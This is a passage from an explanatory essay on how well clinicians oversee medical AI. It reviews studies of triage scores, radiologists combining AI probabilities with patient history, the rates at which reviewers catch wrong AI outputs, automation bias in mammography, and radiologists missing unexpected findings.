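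Knowing that doctors add something on average does not tell a hospital which patients need them. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied this question in the same patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. Although there were only nine inputs, 2,893 of the patients fell into 669 groups with identical values, most too small to analyse, so the researchers formed seven larger groups. Patients in each of these are "indistinguishable" in the sense that no decision tree limited to three successive questions about the inputs should be able to do much to separate those who would come to harm from the others.

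Doctors' decisions still helped predict outcomes within these groups, and they helped most in one of them. But using the decisions for all 724 held-out patients lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

The groups are more useful for deciding which cases to send to doctors. For each group, a hospital can admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to a doctor. One such policy left a single group to doctors and settled the other 86% of cases by rule. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who didn't need admission, compared with 77.0% under the doctors. But it admitted only 97.4% of those who came to harm, below the guideline minimum of 99%, so Alur and colleagues caution against using it for real triage. In the groups settled by rule, doctors would also have no chance to act on a decisive fact that the model lacks. If a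 patient on blood thinners falls into a group that is sent home automatically, no doctor considers the drug before the patient leaves.

### Why better-informed radiologists did not make better use of AI

Having information that a model lacks is different from combining it well with the model's output. The working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) reports an experiment that studied both with 227 professional radiologists. The cases were chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Depending on the case, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI model's probabilities for various findings, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI received. The researchers used the average opinion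 of five experienced chest radiologists as the answer key.

The history brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the answer key, although some of that gain may have arisen because the five experts had read the history too. The AI's probabilities made no significant difference on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did take those probabilities into account, as seeing them narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%. Their estimates improved when the AI put the probability of a finding close to zero, and got worse when it gave an intermediate one.

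In principle there was something to gain. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of the radiologist's estimate and the AI's would reach an AUC of 0.88, against 0.85 for the AI alone. To see why the radiologists missed it, the researchers fitted a formula to the way estimates changed:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts the AI's result as evidence only to the extent that it adds to the radiologist's own reading. The version that best fitted the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.87. With b at 0.26, an AI result that should multiply the odds of disease by six multiplies them by only about 1.6. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias. The radiologists had seen the AI's accuracy figures and 50 worked examples beforehand, so unfamiliarity is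 not an obvious explanation.

Underweighting alone would only have made the AI less helpful, so it cannot explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists perform worse. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists treating the AI's result as an independent observation, even though the radiologist and the AI work from the same X-ray and often respond to the same shadow.

Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients and the AI gives a probability of 40%. Taken alone, that is evidence for disease. But suppose the radiologist has already seen a shadow, and the AI usually gives 70% for shadows like it. The radiologist should then lower their estimate, because 40% is low for such a shadow. If they forget that the AI's probability also reflects the shadow, they will raise it instead. The researchers calculated that ignoring this overlap would shift radiologists' estimates in the wrong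 direction in 21.5% of assessments.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Their main results concern two broad findings that the AI had learned to detect, so the calculation leaves out anything on the X-ray that the AI has no label for. If a hospital left a case to the AI alone, it would have no radiologist reading the X-ray who might notice those other findings.

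### What the reviewer has to supply

A patient who takes blood thinners may have a bleeding score of 1, which supports sending them home. To override the score for a good reason, a doctor has to find out about the drug, know that the score doesn't include it, and understand how it affects bleeding. The doctor must then weigh an unnecessary night in hospital against a haemorrhage at home, and can repeat a blood test in a few hours if the answer is still unclear. Oversight has to supply the knowledge, the judgement and the option to retest, and a reviewer who lacks one of them can make the wrong decision despite having the others.

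Intensive care has harder examples. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) followed six care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud about four complicated sepsis patients. For three of the four, each physician had help from software that drew on the records of the 100 most similar past patients. The researchers did not score the decisions, so the examples show how the clinicians reasoned but not whether they were right.

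**Facts about this patient.** The software flagged one patient's history of heart-valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluids. But the case description mentioned a recent heart ultrasound that showed no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for further evidence and decided that the old problem had resolved and the patient could take more fluid.

Other facts come up only in conversation with the patient. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine an AI system that recommends full-dose blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and describes past bad experiences with these drugs. Pozzi and colleagues point out that what patients say about their illness may not fit any category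 the software can process.

A reviewer needs to know which factors the model already includes. Fainting is one of the nine inputs to the bleeding score, so a doctor who raises a patient's estimated risk because of a faint counts it twice. Blood thinners are not an input, so the doctor should give them full weight. This is the same overlap problem as in the X-ray experiment, but here a doctor can check for it against the list of inputs.

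The reviewer also has to judge whether the model suits the patient. A clinician in a neurological unit told Sivaraman and colleagues that protecting the brain can matter more than meeting the blood-pressure targets in sepsis protocols. Another physician doubted there was enough data for AI to make treatment decisions for patients with both sepsis and hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure caused by liver disease. Even a model that suits the patient may have been built to answer the wrong question. One physician thought risk of death was the right thing to predict, while another was more concerned with how to get patients off blood-pressure drugs.

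**Causal understanding.** For one patient, the software indicated that similar patients had done best without fluids or vasopressors. This surprised a physician, who then considered whether propofol, a sedative often used for patients on ventilators, was lowering the patient's blood pressure. If so, the infection might be less severe than it looked. The physician decided to give some fluid anyway and to stop if the patient improved. The untreated patients may also have done better because they were less ill to begin with, so the comparison does not prove that treatment does harm, just as the pneumonia data did not prove that asthma protects patients.

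A plausible causal story can also produce one of the false exceptions that Dawes, Faust and Meehl described. When the software favoured giving another patient neither fluids nor vasopressors, one physician objected that the patient probably had hepatorenal syndrome and needed a higher blood pressure, and chose vasopressors. The clinicians who treated her had given fluids but no vasopressor. This doesn't prove the physician wrong, but it shows that experienced doctors can reach different decisions about the same patient.

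**The reviewer must judge how bad each error would be.** Pozzi and colleagues' doctor has to weigh a clot that might grow against a bleed that the treatment might cause, in a patient who has bled before. The model's accuracy cannot settle that comparison. In the bleeding study, the rule "admit if the score is above 7" was right far more often than the doctors. But for every 1,000 patients, it would have sent home about 109 more who came to harm than the doctors did, and admitted about 348 fewer who didn't need it. The doctors' choices are better if sending home a patient who comes to harm is more than about three times as bad as admitting one who didn't need it.

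Reviewers make this kind of judgement whether or not they state it. From radiologists' follow-up recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. A radiologist with those priorities should recommend follow-up whenever the probability of disease is above one in three. Two radiologists who agree on the probability but have different priorities will make different decisions about overriding the same output, and a hospital that records only the override can't tell whether they disagreed about the probability or the priorities.

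A clinician can test the patient to get information that is not among a narrow model's inputs. Physicians in the sepsis study often gave a small amount of fluid to see how the patient responded. One proposed a rapid dose of 250 to 500 millilitres for a patient whose need for vasopressors was uncertain. A clinician on one of the teams said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information". Clinicians also used bedside ultrasound, or raised a patient's legs to see whether extra blood returning to the heart helped. The results of these tests are open to interpretation, but they give a reviewer who distrusts an output more evidence, so the reviewer doesn't have to either accept the output or replace it with a guess.

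### When the reviewer sees only what the model sees

Reviewers who read images remotely lose much of this information. Most of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment worked for companies that read images for hospitals elsewhere. The notes such readers receive vary widely. Some list only the main symptom, and others contain no clinical information.

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the patch is likely to be pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, blood becomes more likely, and so does cancer. The patch looks the same in both patients, so neither the model nor a radiologist who has only the image can use the cough to tell them apart. However skilled that radiologist was, the swap test would find no private information in their decisions.

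A second look at the same image is still useful because a radiologist may spot a tumour or a missed bleed. Among X-rays to which the AI gave similar probabilities, the radiologists' estimates were higher when the finding was present, though some of those radiologists also had the patient's history. Remote review can therefore cover a missing output and some mistakes within the model's task, but it can't cover a missing input unless somebody sends the reviewer the missing fact.

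Clinical history can matter much more for a particular patient than it does on average. The 4.0% average gain includes many patients whose history changed nothing, and it covers two findings that are visible on an X-ray. Remote readers also can't question or examine the patient, or watch how treatment goes. They can know the model's intended use as well as anyone, but they have few facts about the patient to compare it with.

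One patient in the brain-bleed table is on blood thinners and fell three weeks ago. If the scan request lists only "headache", a remote radiologist has no particular reason to look twice for a thin, slow bleed. The referring doctor could add "fall three weeks ago, on blood thinners" in a few seconds.

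## How often reviewers catch a wrong output

A note that a patient fell and takes blood thinners helps the patient only if the radiologist acts on it when the model is wrong. The catch rate is the share of a model's wrong outputs that reviewers correct before those outputs affect care. In experiments with doctors, it has ranged from just over half to more than four in five. None of those experiments tested dangers for which the model gives no output.

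Researchers more often report how accurate reviewers are with the model's help. When there are only two possible answers, the two figures are linked:

accuracy with the model = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

A study's catch rate, the share of a model's errors that reviewers catch, means little unless the study also gives the share of right answers they reject. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors but also reject 10% of its right answers. Their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 89%, slightly worse than the model alone.

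### Wrong labels

Schlicker and colleagues designed their heart-sound experiment to show what doctors do when a model that has worked well starts to fail. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in their first years of practice and 11 were more experienced. Each judged four blocks of ten recordings. The classifier's label was right for nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. The researchers set these labels by hand and piloted the recordings to make the blocks about equally difficult. They told participants beforehand that the classifier had been 96% accurate in validation, but not that it would get worse.

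Half of the participants saw the classifier's label before they heard the recording. The other half worked under cognitive forcing, where they had to give their own answer before they saw the label and could then change it. Their first answers also show how well doctors did unaided.

With the classifier's help, average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so harder recordings cannot explain the drop. From the second block on, participants were more accurate than the failing classifier but less accurate than the unaided answers. They rejected some of the wrong labels, but the ones they accepted lowered their accuracy more than the right labels raised it.

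Every label in the last block was wrong, so a is zero and the 58% score is also the catch rate. Guessing would have caught 50%. Participants' scores varied much more than at the start, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points against 11, so some participants rejected most of the wrong labels and others rejected few. In the first block, only one label in ten was wrong, and the published average is not enough to work out how many participants caught it. But by the formula, a score of 81% with a classifier that was right 90% of the time means that participants rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct labels.

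By the end, 20 of the 40 labels had been wrong. Six participants (12.5%) then reported without prompting that the classifier had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the classifier fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner. In the cognitive-forcing group, it fell even for answers given before seeing the label, although those answers had not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that doctors mistakenly questioned their own judgement instead of the classifier.

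The experiment gives no sign that cognitive forcing helps with this task, but it is poor evidence that forcing does harm. In the last block, participants who had to answer first got 52% correct, against 65% for the others, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A rough test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.09 for this gap, so it may be chance. The block is also hard to interpret. As an extra sign of malfunction, the researchers had paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so either the wrong labels or the mismatched pictures could have produced the result. The block also always came last, after participants had judged 30 recordings.

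Besides the sound, the participants knew only the patient's age group and sex and where on the chest the stethoscope had been, and they could not examine anyone. An earlier, much larger experiment gave clinicians more information, and wrong outputs misled them too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

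Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing diseases the patients did not have, The Hospitalist reported.

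About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. For the biased models, it highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in old age. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected the heatmaps to show clinicians that something was wrong with the model. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with heatmaps, and the 2.3-point difference from the group without them could easily have been due to chance. Two-thirds of participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, so many may not have realised what a misplaced highlight meant.

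These clinicians took the survey in 2022 and early 2023, and heatmaps are a crude kind of explanation. A later review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result among 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. It reached 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but that further gain was not statistically significant. The experiment measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the heatmap helped the surgeons with the cases the model got wrong.

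### Dangerous doses

Intensive-care doctors did much better when the wrong output was an extreme drug dose. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 of them in a simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a paper chart, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, for 228 trials in total. For each patient, the doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen, and could then change the prescription. The researchers also asked whether the doctor would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

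Each doctor reviewed six recommendations, two of which were unsafe. One unsafe recommendation sharply increased the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. If asking for a senior colleague's opinion also counts as a catch, the figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92%, though the increase is not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

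The paper's abstract compares 92% with 29%, but only the 92% includes requests for advice, so the comparison overstates the doctors' performance. Without those requests, the figures are 83% and 29%. The requests are also weak evidence that doctors caught the error. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before they had seen any recommendation, in 57% after an unsafe one and in 36% after a safe one, so some would have asked whatever the recommendation was. No senior colleague reviewed the cases, so counting the requests as catches assumes that one would have rejected the dose.

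Stopping 29% of safe advice would matter more in a hospital than it did in the simulation, where a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only one in 20 were unsafe, doctors behaving as they did in the simulation would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, along with about 276 of the 950 safe ones. About seven in eight of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Many of those stops would be reasonable disagreements, since nobody knows the best dose for a particular sepsis patient and the doctors' own first choices varied widely. But staff who keep stopping advice that turns out to be sound will probably stop advice less often, and they may then let more unsafe advice through.

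A doctor can also refuse a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice when they measured each shift as a fraction of the distance between the doctor's first choice and the recommendation. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would limit the harm where one is available.

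The conditions favoured the doctors. Festor and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves, without using a real AI system, and chose unsafe doses that most specialists would find inappropriate. They acknowledge that this may exaggerate how often doctors would stop a bad recommendation. Participants also worked without time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the software prospectively on new patients.

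### Errors that other evidence could expose

A reviewer who can't see anything wrong with a single output may still discover that the model is unreliable, either from what happens to patients or from records that contradict it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn from outcomes. In two online experiments, they asked doctors to imagine treating an invented disease with a drug still in development. They analysed the answers of the 223 doctors who passed the attention checks. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were in fact unrelated to how well the drug worked.

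| | Drug works equally for everyone (105 doctors) | Drug does nothing (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Treated: "high" / "low" sensitivity patients | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Effectiveness rating out of 100: "high" / "low" | 69.5 / 51 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, acting on the label made it look correct. The average doctor treated about 27 of the "high" patients and 17 of the "low" ones, and so would have seen about 19 recoveries in the "high" group and 14 in the "low" group. A doctor who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the label was right. To find the error, the doctor had to compare recovery rates among treated patients, which were 70% in both groups.

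The second experiment offered plainer evidence. The average doctor left about 19 "low" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, the same proportion as among treated patients. Yet the doctors rated the useless drug as moderately effective even for the "low" group.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been reasonable for doctors who knew nothing else about the disease. Participants also had no examination findings or medical history to check the label against. But the experiment was easier than practice in one way, because participants saw each outcome immediately and on the same screen, while an emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never learn the outcome.

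The best evidence from real work comes from outside medicine. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from welfare, criminal-justice and behavioural-health records. A fault made some database searches return zeros, so some scores were wrong, and the county found out only later. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

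Staff often made the right decision when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices, since social workers later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

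Staff were less successful at catching scores that were too high. The highest scores for a child's risk of later removal from home triggered a flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged report. They dismissed 43% of mistakenly flagged reports, not much more than the 34% for all flagged reports. A later paper with the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), adjusted for the month, staff member and type of allegation, and again found that staff compensated for scores that were too low. It included only 41 mistaken flags, and there was weak evidence, short of statistical significance, that some of them had led staff to open needless investigations.

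This field case matters because the staff, families and fault were all real, and no ethics committee would let researchers deliberately give child-welfare staff wrong scores. But it doesn't give an unbiased catch rate, because the fault did not occur at random. Fogliato and colleagues warn that families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk in ways that staff could hear on the phone.

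Staff may also have got these cases right without detecting any error, because they gave the score little weight. After the adjustments, the general link between score and decision was no stronger once the software was in use, except among families who qualified for a flag. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. People who ignore a score avoid its errors but also get no benefit when it is right.

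The case applies best to hospital models that calculate a score from electronic records, such as a sepsis model. A laboratory link that returned zeros would be a similar fault, and a ward doctor could open the original results and talk to the patient, just as the hotline staff could check the county's records and listen to the caller. We can infer little from it about a remote radiologist, who may have only the image. The hotline staff had also learned the job before the software arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start afterwards would do as well, but they can't tell from their data.

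### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways at once that comparing them cannot isolate a cause.

| Study | The error | What else reviewers could use | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | A wrong "normal" or "abnormal" | The recording, age group and sex | 58% caught in the last block |
| Jabbour and colleagues | A biased probability of disease | History, examination, laboratory results, X-ray | Accuracy 11.3 points below unaided |
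| Festor and colleagues | An extreme dose | Chart, monitor, mannequin, nurse | 83% stopped |
| Vinas and colleagues | A label with no meaning | Whether each patient recovered | Most doctors kept following the label |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | A score too low or too high | The phone call and the full records | Often corrected if too low, less often if too high |

The most promising explanation is how far the error departs from normal practice. A doctor can recognise an absurd dose from the number alone, but a wrong "normal" result looks the same as a correct one. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) shows how conspicuous the unsafe doses were, using data from 19 of the intensive-care doctors. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the recommendation by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram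 per minute when the advice was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe. Their own first choices typically differed from the group's average by 0.04. The unsafe advice was therefore about seven times as far from their final doses as their first choices typically were from the group's average.

The fluid doses did not stand out in this way. Their average distance was 155 millilitres an hour for unsafe advice and 171 for safe advice, both less than the doctors' ordinary disagreement of 217. If the researchers had made only the fluid doses wrong, by similar amounts, the doctors might have stopped far fewer of them. This explanation is an inference, because none of these experiments gave reviewers the same case with errors of different sizes.

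Access to other information may also help reviewers catch wrong outputs, but this is an inference and the evidence is mixed. It fits the results for the hotline staff and the intensive-care doctors, but not for the clinicians in the respiratory-failure survey, who were misled despite having the history, examination and laboratory results. The eye-tracking data suggest that the information helps when reviewers have already used it to form their own view. After an unsafe recommendation, the intensive-care doctors looked more at the AI's screen, but not significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin. They had already assessed the patient and settled on a dose, so they could compare the advice with their own judgment.

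A prior view is not enough, however. The cognitive-forcing group in the heart-sound experiment also answered first, and still finished the last block at 52%. Perhaps doctors keep their first judgement only when it rests on several kinds of evidence, or on a skill they are sure of. Researchers could test this by giving some reviewers the full record and others only the model's inputs, then showing both groups the same wrong outputs.

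Researchers have examined expertise more directly than any other factor, though only by comparing people within a study, and have found little effect. Adjusting for work experience or self-rated skill did not change Schlicker and colleagues' results. Doctors with less than five years in intensive care stopped unsafe doses about as often as their seniors did, although they asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for their seniors. The doctors in the invented-disease experiments made the same mistakes as members of the public had in an earlier version of the task.

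All of these comparisons involve small groups or artificial tasks, and senior clinicians aren't necessarily skilled at the specific task being tested. The heart-sound participants rated their stethoscope skills at 3 out of 5 on average, and nearly half had no professional experience. Every doctor in the simulation had recently worked in intensive care. This difference in experience could account for much of the gap between 58% and 83%, but the two experiments aren't enough to tell whether it does.

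Stated accuracy could matter a great deal, because a doctor who believes a high figure has good reason to give way. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of recordings unaided, an invented figure, and believes that the classifier is right about 96%. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

- classifier right, doctor wrong: 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24
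- doctor right, classifier wrong: 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03

If the classifier were right 96% of the time, it should be right in eight disagreements out of nine. But in the third block of the experiment it was right only half the time. At that accuracy, the chance that only the classifier is right is 0.125 and the chance that only the doctor is right is 0.375, so the doctor should be right in three disagreements out of four. A doctor who still believed the 96% figure would defer to the classifier in most of the cases where the doctor was right.

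No experiment in the table varied the stated accuracy, so its role in these results is inferred. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's reliance on a system varied with the accuracy they were told it had. The intensive-care doctors were told only that the software had passed tests on past data, which may have made them more willing to reject its advice. But in Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, how reliable doctors said they thought the AI was did not predict how much they followed its labels.

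Colleagues can help or hinder a doctor's review, and part of the evidence comes from a direct test. In one unsafe scenario per doctor, the simulated nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the advice. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe dose that they had intended to stop. The researchers did not test the effect of a nurse who objects to a bad recommendation, or compare doctors who could call a senior with doctors who could not, so the benefit of a second opinion remains an inference. The mistaken flags on the child-welfare hotline suggest that the purpose of involving a colleague matters. Requiring a supervisor's approval to reject an output makes it harder to override, whereas letting anyone call a senior doctor makes it easier to question.

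The wording of the question may also explain some of the gap. The intensive-care doctors had to say, for every patient, whether they would stop the recommendation, which could lead them to look for a reason to stop it. The heart-sound participants had only to classify the recording and say how confident they were. Three times as many of them reported the classifier's decline once asked about it. This explanation is also an inference, but a hospital could easily test it by adding the question to the reviewer's screen for some cases and leaving it out for others.

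A hospital that wants to apply a catch rate from these studies should start from the kind of error its own model makes. A brain-bleed detector either flags a scan or does not, so its errors cannot look extreme the way a wrong dose can, and the simulation's 83% is probably too high. The 58% may be too low, since radiologists are much better at finding bleeds than the participants in that study were at judging heart sounds. The trainees in Geneva found nearly all the bleeds, but they did not see the software's results. To learn how many bleeds reviewers would still find after the software left a scan unflagged, the hospital would have to test its own radiologists on bleeds as faint as the ones its detector misses.

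## Whether reviewers notice what the model leaves out

Unlike a flagged scan, an unflagged one gives the radiologist no claim to check, and mistakes are rarer among unflagged scans. In the Geneva study of head scans, more than one in four of the detector's flags were false alarms, but only about one in 33 of the unflagged scans showed a missed bleed. A radiologist who checks 20 unflagged scans and finds nothing wrong may well check the next 20 less carefully.

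An unflagged scan looks the same in the queue whether it contains a bleed the software should have marked or a tumour it could never have marked. Researchers have directly tested whether reviewers find targets that the software missed. Whether reviewers notice a different disease is closer to the problem of unanticipated risks, but nearly all the evidence on that comes from experiments without AI.

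### Cancers the software should have marked

Breast screening has long had this problem. The FDA first approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on an image, for mammograms in 1998. By 2016, more than 92% of US facilities offering digital mammography used it (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022, *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology*). Yet Imaging Technology News (2023) reported that several studies found CAD did not improve diagnosis, and others found it could make readers perform worse.

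Radiologists do not seem to believe that an unmarked mammogram is safe. Branch and colleagues gave 28 of them the error rates of a hypothetical CAD system and its result for a mammogram they could not see, then asked how likely cancer was. On average, the radiologists' estimates were too high, even when the result was negative and the stated error rates implied that the system never missed a cancer.

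Readers behaved differently when they had a real mammogram in front of them. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose a set with many AI errors, including 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark and 14 cancer-free cases that it marked wrongly.

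For the 14 cancers the AI had not marked, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without the AI to 39% (between five and six) with it. Experienced readers could therefore see most of these cancers, but they overlooked many of them when the AI was on.

The readers' eye movements changed much less than their results. They made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second on these cases with the AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of about one pause every half minute. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as linking the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But the readers may also have looked at the right spot and dismissed it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an older study of clinicians who missed lung nodules, small growths that can be cancer, on chest X-rays. In about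 30% of the misses, the clinicians had never looked at the nodule. In 25% they had glanced at it and moved on, and in 45% they had examined it and decided not to report it. The absence of an AI mark could make readers more likely to judge such a spot normal without changing where they look.

Readers did better on the 14 wrongly marked cases with the AI than without it. Median specificity, the share of these cases that a reader correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. Fixations on these cases became slightly shorter, falling from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. (AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract attributes them to the false marks.) Hall concludes that the readers handled false marks well, but a specificity of 39% still means wrongly recalling eight or nine of the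 14 women for more tests.

The reason a false mark would help is unclear. On one normal mammogram, the AI displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Or the readers may have been less willing to recall any patient the second time, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity without any change in how they treated the marks. The published comparison cannot rule this out because everyone read without AI first.

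The readers also had little experience with AI, and the study tested only one product. Two-thirds of the test cases were cancers, compared with about 0.4% in a North American screening population, according to the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Wolfe notes that readers miss a disease more often when it is rarer, so the 39% could be optimistic for routine screening.

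AI can still improve screening overall. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti et al., 2026) describes MASAI, a randomised trial in which AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with the standard two readers. The readers in that trial first looked at each mammogram without marks, which may have protected them. Even without that precaution, AI could increase the total number of cancers found while making readers miss more of those it leaves unmarked. If the software failed to mark 15 of every 100 cancers and readers' sensitivity on those 15 fell by 32 percentage points, they would miss about five more cancers. A rise of six percentage points in sensitivity on the other 85 would make up the loss.

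If the software makes readers less watchful for a disease it cannot mark, no correctly marked cases of that disease offset the harm.

### Diseases the software could never mark

A direct test would give radiologists head scans, including some that show a tumour but no bleeding, and compare how many tumours they report with and without a bleed detector's output. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) searched the literature in October 2022 for experiments on a closely related problem. This was inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task. They found 14 papers. Five were on radiology, and all five tested people reading images without AI.

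The best-known study of whether radiologists notice what they are not looking for was published in 2013 by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for nodules and inserted into the last scan a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not notice the gorilla. More than half of those 20 looked directly at it but failed to recognise it. Wu and Wolfe report that these radiologists looked at the gorilla for about a third of a second on average.

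*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the gorilla test with a real illness. Radiologists have objected that a gorilla is a poor substitute for a disease, because a radiologist looking for pneumonia knows that a lung can also contain cancer but has no reason to consider gorillas. In the study, fifty radiologists marked nodules on a series of chest CT scans. The last scan came from a patient who also had swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. Afterwards, 33 of the 50 (66%) reported no sign of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) reported no sign of swollen nodes.

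The researchers then gave 30 other radiologists the same scan and a list of possible findings to tick. Only one missed the mass and three missed the nodes, so the abnormalities were easy to see when radiologists were prompted to consider them. In the first group, neither years of experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who noticed the mass, and chest specialists did no better than the rest. A hospital therefore can't assume that choosing reviewers with more seniority will prevent such misses.

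Both miss rates depend on how the study was set up. The 66% comes from one patient's scan, displayed at a setting suited to lungs, with instructions that mentioned only nodules. The second group's 3% comes from reviewers whose list named "a breast mass". A radiologist who reads a whole head scan after a bleed detector has moved it up the queue has a broader task than the first group and should notice more. A reviewer whose only job is to accept or reject the detector's marks is in much the same position as the first group.

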